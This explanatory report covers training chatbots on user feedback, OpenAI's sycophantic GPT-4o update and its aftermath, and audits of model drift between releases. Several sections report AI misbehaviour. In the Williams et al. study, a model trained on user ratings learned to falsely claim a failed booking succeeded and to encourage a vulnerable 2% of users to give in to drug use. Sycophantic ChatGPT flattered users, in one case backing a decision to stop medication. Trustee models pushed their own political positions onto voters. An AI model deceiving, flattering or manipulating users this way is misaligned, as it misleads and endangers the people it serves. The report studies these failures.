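Training repeatedly reinforces whatever earns a good rating, so a weakness in the feedback that hardly matters in a survey can come to dominate the model's behaviour. Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows this with real users. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But this compares different users, and enthusiastic people may both leave more hearts and come back more, so it doesn't show that a model that earns more hearts will keep more people.

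Meta's reward model predicted hearts very well. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which users gave those versions hearts. But it penalised justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It had learned to predict warm reactions, which people give to accurate answers only some of the time.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, emotional uses where the British trial suggests early reactions are least reliable. Even with the middle weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled, and replies from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions. The 9.7% rise in hearts at the middle weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

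In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored how far training on user ratings could go wrong, months before OpenAI added thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's training. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking failed. Simulated users couldn't see the attempt and disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling.

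The booking case is the clearest example of a rating that the user would take back, because the user gives a thumbs up before discovering that there is no ticket. Asking a few days later might fix this particular rating, but a company that wants feedback on every message has to ask before the user knows the consequences.

In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

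A hypothetical example shows why the other 98% don't prevent this. Suppose everyone gives sound advice a thumbs up 60% of the time, while the vulnerable 2% give encouragement a thumbs up 90% of the time and the rest do so only 10% of the time.

| What the model does | Overall share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 60.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 60.6% |

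The targeted model gets the highest score, so training favours it. But its advantage is only 0.6 points, and a developer looking at the average would see a slightly better model. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both methods helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

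The experiment can't show how often this would happen with real users, because the researchers decided what feedback the simulated users would give and gave the vulnerable ones backgrounds that marked them as gullible or overdependent. Real vulnerable users are harder to identify, though they also reveal more about themselves over months of conversation. The result is best taken as showing that a training method can lead a model to exploit a small group of users if that group exists and the model can recognise it.

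Newer methods try to learn from what users write instead of from a heart or a thumb. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and replies that she wanted one word. The method shows the model her complaint and recalculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in its original answer. The training signal for token i is

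$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, y_i is the token, and y_{<i} is the part of the answer before it. If o is a complaint that lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the signal is log 0.2, or about −1.6, so training makes that token less likely. The model learns to give the answer it would have given if it had been given the user's reaction in advance.

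Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this on 14,000 logged conversations between real people and older OpenAI models. On a benchmark of general helpfulness, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A smaller model improved more on helpfulness but got slightly worse at difficult prompts. The people in those conversations never used the retrained models, so the benchmarks can't show whether they would have been more satisfied. The researchers used simulated users to test adaptation to individuals.

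A written complaint gives a developer much more information than a missing heart, but it is still an immediate reaction. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, a model that sees her objection may be more likely to agree with her, and training would then teach it to agree before she objects. Whether this happens depends on how well the model distinguishes a valid correction from a mistaken objection.

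*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes that models keep learning from records of their use, including error messages and descriptions of what happened. Such feedback avoids some of the problems with ratings, since a failed booking produces an error whether or not the user is pleased. It is less useful for qualities such as tone, where users disagree about what counts as success. Neither project trained continuously on live users. Meta came closer with 15 versions of its chat characters, and it measured success by engagement.

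### Asking a model to weigh the long term

If immediate reactions are unreliable, a developer could ask a model to estimate what would be good for the user in the long run. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what changes when a model does this. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters and had four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, decide how each voter should vote on a range of policies.

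As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each vote would be for the person in the short and long term, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the estimates. In one version of the method, the value of voting yes was

$$U_{\text{yes}} = \alpha\,u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

where α is the weight on the short term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carbon limit is worth 40 to a voter in the short term and 80 in the long term, while voting against it is worth 60 and 50. With α at 0.8, the totals are 48 for yes and 58 for no, so the trustee votes no. With α at 0.2, they are 72 and 52, and it votes yes.

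Giving more weight to the long term generally moved votes towards expert opinion on the five issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change. Average support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on contested issues, votes moved towards the answer the model gave when it wasn't answering on anyone's behalf. Average support for more immigration, for instance, rose from 59% to 92%.

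The models' own positions on contested issues leaned liberal, so the change affected some voters much more than others.

| Simulated voters | Agreement with the model's own position, as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off in which trustees are better informed on settled questions but more biased on open ones. The evidence that trustees are better informed is weaker than it looks, because every model's own position agreed with the experts on all five settled issues. A trustee that ignored the voter's interests and voted for the model's own position could have produced both results. A fairer test would need issues where the model's position differs from expert consensus.

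The study also has no real voters who could say whether the trustee served them better. Its main lesson is that a developer that replaces users' ratings with a model's estimate of their long-term welfare may remove one bias and introduce another, which most affects people who disagree with the model.

### Whether it is paternalism to override a choice

Suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister and asks to hear that she was right. Her request is legal, and criticizing her for her own good when she asked for support is paternalistic. The developer knows little about her or her sister, and its idea of what is good for her may reflect its own values or its fear of bad publicity. Fulay and colleagues also warn that trustee models could erode people's autonomy and give model providers more power over decisions.

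The usual reply is that the developer can use the user's later judgement instead of the initial rating. This clearly works for the false booking, since no user stranded at an airport would still approve of the response she gave a thumbs up.

The standard of later judgement is harder to apply to the present evidence on flattery and warmth. The British trial asked people for their judgement repeatedly, and after twenty conversations they still found warmer models a little more engaging. This supports making a model less warm than first impressions suggest, but not cold. In the American three-week trial, people continued to rate flattery as more helpful, so by this standard, removing it has little support so far from people who have experienced it.

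However, people might approve of flattery in those later judgements because it had already influenced them. Cheng and colleagues found that flattered participants became more certain they were right, and many described the sycophantic model as objective or fair. Users can similarly get used to a model's warmth.

Researchers could avoid this problem by waiting until the quarrel is over, when people can judge the advice by something other than the model's account of events. They could randomly assign people to a supportive or frank model, then show everyone both kinds of reply a few months later and ask which they would rather have received. If both groups preferred the frank reply, a developer would be justified in overriding immediate ratings. If each group preferred the kind it had been given, later judgements would mostly reflect which model people had used.

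The longest of these trials ran for four weeks, which is too short to show whether harms grow or level off over years. Its participants had agreed to keep talking to one model, so it also can't show whether they would have tired of the model and left. Experiments with simulated users can't show these things either, because a simulated user doesn't live with the effects of an answer and can't come to regret it later.

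Letting users choose a style would avoid paternalism, but Ibrahim and colleagues doubt it would be enough, because most people in their experiment chose flattery. That conclusion holds only if the choice was a mistake. The 500 people who made it had not been told about the effects of a sycophantic model, and they were a different group from those who had used one for three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings would change what people choose. If people still chose flattery after learning what it might do to their other relationships, the case for overriding them would be much weaker.

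Cheng and colleagues analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in a dispute. Of the participants who had received non-sycophantic replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. The other person would therefore have a complaint about sycophantic replies even if the user preferred them on reflection, because the user's judgement can't settle how the model should treat someone who never used it. A developer that makes its model franker for that person's sake isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for the user's own good.

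## Records of updates that users objected to

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it within five days because it was too flattering. The company published a long account of the failure. Its records of later updates are shorter but cover enough cases to ask whether OpenAI corrects its mistakes, gives in to whoever complains most, or overcorrects from one complaint to the next.

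### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch. Its staff usually test small training changes one at a time, then combine the promising ones into a new version. The April version combined changes to memory, more recent data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

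Adding a new signal can reduce the primary signal's share of the total weight even if the primary signal's own weight doesn't change. For example, if the primary signal has a hypothetical weight of 0.6 out of a total of 1, and the developer adds thumbs ratings with a weight of 0.2, the total rises to 1.2 and the primary signal's share falls from 60% to 50%.

Nearly all the signs before launch were good. The automated tests generally looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judged their reactions by thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. But it had just trained the model to earn thumbs up, so getting more of them in the trial was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

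OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said that this GPT-4o update felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch checks did not test for it. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

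The staff weren't rating single answers in the middle of a conversation, so their judgment provided a second measurement that could expose a biased signal. In hindsight, their unease looks like a clear warning. But OpenAI's account doesn't give how often its testers feel uneasy about versions that turn out fine, so it's hard to know how much weight such unease deserves.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users shared screenshots in which ChatGPT praised whatever they had written, and one wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine (Infobae, 2026). OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about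 24 hours.

OpenAI could act that quickly because it still had an earlier version to return to. But users also lost the update's changes to memory and data, whether or not those had done any harm.

OpenAI may not have been following its users when it reversed the update. It said the model's behaviour wasn't meeting "our expectations", and its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. It didn't publish ratings from the days after the launch. If the people in the trial were typical, most users may still have liked the update on the day OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI would then have acted on its own judgment of what was good for users, and the people who complained in public would have been right about the model but in the minority.

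The rollback removed that version, but it didn't settle the problem. Eighteen months later, OpenAI was again adjusting ChatGPT to flatter people less.

### What became of the promises

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and conceded that a single default can't capture the preferences of 500 million weekly users. It made several promises there and in the longer account that followed. Outsiders can check some of them against OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes to its models.

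| Promise | Later record |
|---|---|
| Tell users about subtle updates | Largely kept. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a change as small as fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". |
| Explain the known limitations of each update | Kept for a voice update in June 2025, but not for five updates to style between January and May 2026. |
| Offer several default personalities | Kept by January 2026, when users could choose a base style and adjust warmth and emoji. |
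| Let volunteers test some updates early | Partly kept at most. OpenAI tried a merger of two ChatGPT modes on some subscribers first, but they may not have volunteered. |
| Check for sycophancy before launch | Kept for GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI published sycophancy scores with the model. Unclear for the five style updates, which it announced without any. |
| Treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch | Unclear. In October 2026, OpenAI released an update that made more factual errors than the version it replaced. |
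| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | Outsiders can't check this, because the weights are private. |

OpenAI communicates better about its updates than it used to. In August 2024, it announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer and admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the responses differed. On 25 April 2025, it described the sycophantic update as more "proactive" and better at guiding conversations, but didn't mention the new reward signal. By 2026, it was at least naming the habits it wanted to remove.

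The promises that matter most for training are the hardest to check. Long-term satisfaction may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because participants in the three-week American trial still found the flattering chatbot more helpful at the end.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default for all logged-in users. OpenAI presented this as a simplification, because one system would now switch between models automatically. It hasn't published what it knew beforehand about how attached users were to GPT-4o.

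Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some said they had lost a model they relied on. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and later that month it made GPT-5 warmer. Free users got the warmer GPT-5 but couldn't go back to GPT-4o.

Users could have complained about gushing in April and coldness in August without changing their preferences. Someone who always wanted a warmth of 6 out of 10 would have objected to a 9 in April and a 3 in August. The two protests may also have come from different people. And because users adapt to the model they have, some of the attachment to GPT-4o probably came from using it. People who started with GPT-5 would not have had that attachment.

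Restoring the old model was a sensible response to this uncertainty, because OpenAI didn't have to decide whether the protesters were typical. Those who could pay got the model they wanted, and everyone else kept the new default. The arrangement lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It later gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, another older model.

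OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Among several hundred million users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. The 0.1% may also be a share of all users, including free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If so, and if, say, one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, then 2% of the people who had the option chose it. Even that figure would leave out people who liked GPT-4o but didn't look for it in a menu, or who had already left.

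OpenAI used a similar argument in November 2026 when it announced the end of two older voice modes. It said in *Poznámky k vydaniu*, the Slovak edition of its release notes, that voice use had nearly doubled since it introduced GPT-Live in July, and that practically everyone who talks to ChatGPT now uses the new model. This is a stronger argument than pointing to the small share of users who choose an old model, since people seem to be talking to ChatGPT more. But a developer can move people to a new product by making it the easiest one to open, so high use doesn't prove that they prefer it. OpenAI is keeping the older Advanced Voice mode for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can do both, but it didn't keep GPT-4o for users who preferred its manner.

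### Less flattery and more errors in GPT-6 Luna

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that ChatGPT users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go, had been using for three weeks. The update made its answers shorter and reduced what OpenAI called excessively flattering language, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. Plus and Pro subscribers would get the new version only after using up their allowance of the main model.

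OpenAI's reason for acting when it did isn't public. The company collects complaints about individual answers, and its safety report on the 7 October version, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on performance in cases flagged by users. But no user revolt comparable to those of 2025 prompted this update, and OpenAI had other reasons to be careful about flattery, including a lawsuit that Arizona's attorney general had filed two weeks earlier. Shorter answers are also cheaper to produce, which matters because in August OpenAI had promised free users unlimited text chat, in *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026).

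Infobae reported the update's drawbacks, using OpenAI's addendum to its safety report. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions.

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length on HealthBench, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
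| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Answers became about 12% shorter, and every health score fell. The largest drop, about a sixth of the score, was on the hardest questions. The mental health score fell by 3.05 points, and the new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's error was similar and independent, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance but probably isn't.

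The new version also made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI showed these results in a chart without printing the numbers, so readers can't tell the exact size of the increase. Both October versions still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that free users had in August, so accuracy declined during October but remained better than in August.

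The model lost 2.2 points on HealthBench after the update, but outsiders can't tell what users gained. OpenAI's note included no sample conversations and no comparison of flattery before and after, as the technology site Mixed pointed out in remarks that Infobae reported.

OpenAI may well have been right to make the trade. Someone who asks about a headache might understand a short, direct answer better than a long one that covers more of the test's criteria. But the evidence on what users want is mixed. Participants in *PRISM-X* tended to pick longer first replies and gave higher ratings to more flattering conversations. A developer that followed these choices and ratings wouldn't have made this update. Yet many users complain about padding and praise, so the update could bring the model closer to what they want on reflection while lowering its ratings.

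OpenAI has promised to treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and in 2025 it listed hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, among those faults. It evidently didn't consider the increase in errors here serious enough to block the update. Blocking every update that made anything worse would be unworkable, since few changes improve everything at once, but OpenAI hasn't explained how large an increase would have stopped this one.

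### The merger of Chat and Work

ChatGPT has offered subscribers two modes, one for conversation and one for tasks such as building a website or a presentation. In November 2026, OpenAI began merging them for a small group of subscribers to Pro, its most expensive individual plan. Users in the trial can bring files into a conversation and steer the model as it works, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*. A wider rollout is due in December.

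The two modes differ in style. In TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone*, a journalist describes asking each of them "How are you?" Work answered politely in two short sentences. Chat added an emoji and a joke about the week's AI news, and asked how he was. The article's title comes from a Reddit user who said that the merged version had become a standard assistant and that casual conversations now kept turning into offers of help and lists of options. Another critic argued that people who use Chat want someone to talk to about life and hobbies, so a model that completes tasks more efficiently doesn't serve them better.

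Other subscribers objected to the limits on use. Chats and tasks will share one allowance, so someone who uses it up on a presentation may be unable to ask an advanced model a question until the allowance resets. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most subscribers shouldn't have to wait for resets more often, though heavy users might, according to Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (2026). Chats with Instant, the quickest model, won't count towards the limit, but one subscriber said on Reddit that he didn't trust Instant's answers and was looking for alternatives.

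OpenAI had more warning here than in April 2025 because it invited comments while only a few people had the new version, but it hadn't changed its plan when TechRadar reported the complaints. Users in the trial could get something closer to the old experience by selecting "Latest" in the model list, but it was unclear how long that option would remain.

The journalist struggled to find anyone online who was happy with the merger. This is weak evidence that most users dislike it, since people satisfied with a redesign rarely write about it. The evidence also comes from Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month and probably use ChatGPT more intensively than most. But OpenAI asked these subscribers for their views, so it would be odd to ignore them as unrepresentative.

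Competition may not help them much either. Anthropic had already merged its Claude chatbot with Cowork, its product for tasks, in September, so a subscriber who leaves because of OpenAI's merger will find a similar design at Anthropic.

### Whether OpenAI corrects mistakes or answers the loudest

The most favourable reading of these cases is that OpenAI notices mistakes and fixes them. The April rollback and two smaller cases that involved no public campaign support this. In one, in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini after less than a week. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in responses flagged for their content.

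In the other case, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two of its settings on 10 January 2026, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also reduced the time at the Extended setting, which people choose because they want the model to think for longer. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. This fault lasted five times as long as the sycophantic update, perhaps because a slightly hasty answer is much harder for a user to notice than praise for a terrible idea.

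In all three cases, OpenAI could return to something it had used before. Flattery is harder to correct because there is no satisfactory earlier version, so OpenAI has had to keep adjusting new models. The system card for GPT-5, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, shows progress. On a test of sycophancy where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In live traffic, sycophancy fell by about 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. But OpenAI was still working on flattery in October 2026.

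A more sceptical reading is that OpenAI responds to the loudest users. The return of GPT-4o fits this well, because a vocal group got its model back within days. Paying customers may also have an advantage. On 29 October 2026, according to the *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI cancelled a reduction in what some Pro subscribers could use, a month after telling them about it by email. OpenAI didn't explain why, but an obvious possibility is that it feared losing people who pay $200 a month.

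The volume of complaints alone doesn't explain the rest of the record. OpenAI retired GPT-4o even though its remaining users were the people most likely to object, and it has so far kept to the merger. It also made changes that loud complaints don't account for, to help people who were in no position to campaign. In October 2025, it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in mental or emotional distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped, and responses that fell short of the company's standard declined by 65% to 80%. OpenAI both set that standard and measured the results.

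These cases fit better with a company that gives way to objections when it can do so by giving up little, though with so few cases this is only a guess. OpenAI's plan to turn ChatGPT into a single product for conversation and work will test it. Abandoning that plan to satisfy the people who object would be a bigger concession than the one OpenAI made in August 2025, when it offered an old model to subscribers for a few months.

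### Whether the tone swings back and forth

A third possibility is that OpenAI fixes one complaint by causing the next. Its announcements about tone and style give some support to this.

| Date | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | More emoji |
| March 2025 | Fewer emoji and less formatting |
| 22 January 2026 | A more conversational default personality |
| 10 February 2026 | A more measured and grounded tone |
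| 3 March 2026 | Fewer caveats and fewer refusals that lead nowhere |
| 16 March 2026 | Fewer teasing phrases |
| 28 May 2026 | Fewer overly long answers and bullet points |
| August 2026 | More focused answers, and corrections where agreement wouldn't help |
| 29 October 2026 | Shorter answers and less flattery |

The clearest reversal was in emoji use. OpenAI introduced more emoji in January 2025 and asked users what they thought, then advertised fewer two months later. The two changes in early 2026 also look like a reversal, since "more conversational" and "more measured" came only 19 days apart.

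But these short descriptions don't measure the changes. A model can be both conversational and measured, as a good doctor is. The table also covers several models, and each new one may have started with its own problems. Announced updates could alternate between "warmer" and "cooler" while the models get steadily closer to what people want, because each update has less to correct.

The later entries don't alternate much. From March 2026 onwards, most of the changes removed some kind of padding. OpenAI may have found a stable preference and been moving towards it. Or the same fault may have kept returning because training on immediate reactions kept rewarding long, agreeable answers. In that case, each update would have corrected the fault temporarily without changing the reward signal that caused it.

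As in the thermostat models, out-of-date feedback would make warmth swing above and below what users want, while biased feedback would keep it too high or too low. The April 2025 update looks more like bias, because the trial ratings were recent but still misleading. The shift from GPT-4o to the colder GPT-5 could have been an overcorrection, but it could equally have been an unintended side effect of training the model to reason better.

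Measurements are more useful than announcements, as Meta's record shows. Its team published the engagement figures for the failed twelfth version of its chat characters, so outsiders can see that the team detected a fall in engagement, its own standard, and changed its training because of it.

### What the private data would show

Public complaints don't reveal what share of users object to an update. If 50,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had posted complaints about an update in 2025, the complaints would have filled forums and newspapers for days but come from only one user in 10,000. The rest might have been content, or they might have disliked the update just as much and said nothing. The posts would look the same in either case, but OpenAI should respond very differently.

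OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing data it already has on the April 2025 update, showing how people in the trial rated each version and how ratings changed in the days after the full release. If ratings stayed high until the rollback, the company overrode most of its users' immediate reactions. If they fell, many users had tired of flattery within days, and a slightly longer trial might have caught the problem.

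The useful figures for GPT-4o would be how many of the people who could select it did so, and what they did after it was retired. If they switched to a newer model and used it just as happily, that would support OpenAI's decision. If a large share cancelled their subscriptions, the retirement harmed them in a way that the 0.1% figure does not show. Even these data would leave some doubt, because a person who stayed may have given up rather than adapted.

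A better test would keep a small random group on the old version for several months after each update, then ask users of both versions whether their model is too warm, too cold or about right. OpenAI already runs similar short trials before a launch. Continuing them afterwards would take little extra work and would help separate a real preference for the new version from the effect of getting used to it. The company may already do this without publishing the results.

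Outsiders can measure how the models behaved by giving each version the same prompts and comparing the answers, as researchers have done with xAI's Grok. But they can't work out from the release notes what users wanted.

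## Audits of how behaviour changes between releases

Release notes describe the changes a developer intended, so finding the actual changes requires testing the model before and after an update. Outside researchers have done this many times to look for behaviour drift, which is any change in a model's behaviour over time, intended or not. They have found a good deal of it, but they can rarely tell whether it brought a model closer to what its users want.

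### Telling drift from noise

An auditor gives a fixed set of prompts to one version of a model, then repeats them with the same settings when the next version comes out. People, or another model, score both sets of answers by the same rules, for instance by marking whether each answer agrees with the user.

Models choose their words partly at random, so some answers will differ between runs even if the developer has changed nothing. Auditors can measure this by running the whole test twice on the same version. The difference between the two runs is the noise floor, and a difference between versions is weak evidence of a real change unless it is clearly larger than that.

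The choice of prompts adds more chance. Suppose a model agrees with the user on 62% of 500 independent prompts before an update, and on 66% of another 500 after it. The standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{500}+\frac{0.66\times 0.34}{500}}\approx 0.030$$

The gap of 4 points is therefore only 1.3 standard errors. A gap of that size would reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% threshold, with about 1,100 prompts per release. Even then, if the true change were 4 points, about half of all audits of that size would measure a smaller change and miss it. An auditor would need about 2,250 prompts per release for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

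Testing both releases on the same 500 prompts can make a change much easier to detect. Suppose 30 answers switch to agreeing with the user after the update and 10 switch the other way. The net change is again 4 points, but it is now 3.2 standard errors, because few answers changed and most changed in the same direction. If 130 had switched to agreeing and 110 had switched away, the same 4 points would be 1.3 standard errors.

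Rewording a question adds less information than the number of prompts suggests. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested two traits with 30 questions each and worded every question in six ways. The analysis treats the resulting 180 prompts per trait as 30 independent observations, because a model tends to answer all six versions of a question similarly.

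Kaplan checks an audit by running it on cases where the correct result is known. It found no difference between two samples from the same model, as it should. To see how small a change the test could detect, Kaplan caused drift in two small open models by training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Kaplan also asks auditors who find no change to state how large a change they could have missed. With 500 separate prompts per release, the 95% range for the change from 62% to 66% runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10, so a finding of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that the model had stayed the same.

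A model's behaviour can also depend on its settings. One of Kaplan's models, which can reason before it answers, behaved steadily worse with reasoning switched off as the share of harmful advice in its training data rose. With reasoning on, it behaved no worse after training on advice that was three-quarters harmful than after training on correct advice alone. Developers sometimes change such settings without replacing the model, as OpenAI did when it cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026.

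### The prime number test of 2023

The best-known audit of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks including maths problems, sensitive questions, opinion surveys and coding. In one widely reported result, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers as prime in March but only 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

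Noise can't explain a fall of 95 points. Kaplan reports that Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version disagreed with itself when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Every number in the test was prime, so this change of guess lowered the score without showing that GPT-4 had become worse at maths. GPT-3.5 switched its guess the other way, so it seemed to have improved.

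The two accounts don't fully agree. Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that the March version of GPT-4 was 84% accurate at telling primes from composites. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 84% only if 84% of the numbers were prime. So GPT-4 may have lost some ability, though the test with primes alone couldn't show it.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes capability, which is what a model can do, from behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. The distinction matters less to someone whose usual prompt has stopped working. But if both versions of GPT-4 were only guessing whether a number was prime, the huge change in behaviour made the model no more or less useful to anyone who wanted to know.

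In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed three general problems with such tests. A result may depend on the wording of the prompt, the test may not measure what it is meant to, and the model may have seen the questions in training.

### Drift under an unchanged name

Programmers usually access a commercial model by sending its name to the company's servers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two problems that auditors can then face. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the company changes how it delivers the model, for example by adjusting safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the company replaces or removes the model.

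Facchini asked models whether, and how much, to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini first ran the test in September 2025 and repeated it a year later and again five weeks after that, making 248,400 requests in all. By the second round, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used to access it. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

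Every model, including the successors of the retired models, favoured elite founders in every round. The size of the bias changed, so an audit from 2025 would have been right only about its direction. For one successor, the bias affected whether the model invested at all, not how much it invested.

Facchini therefore treats an audit result as valid only until the provider changes the model. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. The model providers in the study promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less notice than promised.

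Outsiders often can't tell which kind of drift has happened. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations, through ordinary chat apps, to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents, from −5 to +5, and 15 imaginary reforms. Each answered twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The table shows the average difference between two scores for the same presidential action.

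| Answers compared | Claude and Gemini | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 | About 1.0 |

Scores from different chatbots on the same day usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, which was more than Claude's or Gemini's scores changed over a month. Much of the apparent drift also appeared from one day to the next. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day but kept the same order for both of that day's runs. If so, an auditor who used same-day differences to estimate noise would have mistaken the effect of shuffling for drift.

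Three sudden changes are harder to dismiss:

- Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the date its knowledge ended, but on six days it said August. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested.
- Mistral moved the account to a new interface on 27 September. The comments became three to four times as long, and the chatbot's stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale.
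- Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. At one setting, 14% of its scores were zero, compared with 2.5% on the other days before the release.

Users would have seen a renamed option in Mistral's app and no change in Claude's. Anthropic's published instructions for Opus 5 didn't change during the month, and Vasilyev doesn't know why the model was briefly neutral. A change that disappears within a week is unlikely to be a lasting response to what users want, though it could have been a trial that the company abandoned.

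*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) queried twelve models almost daily. Vasilyev notes that it found both gradual drift and sudden changes, some of which did not coincide with any known update.

### Scores from one generation to the next

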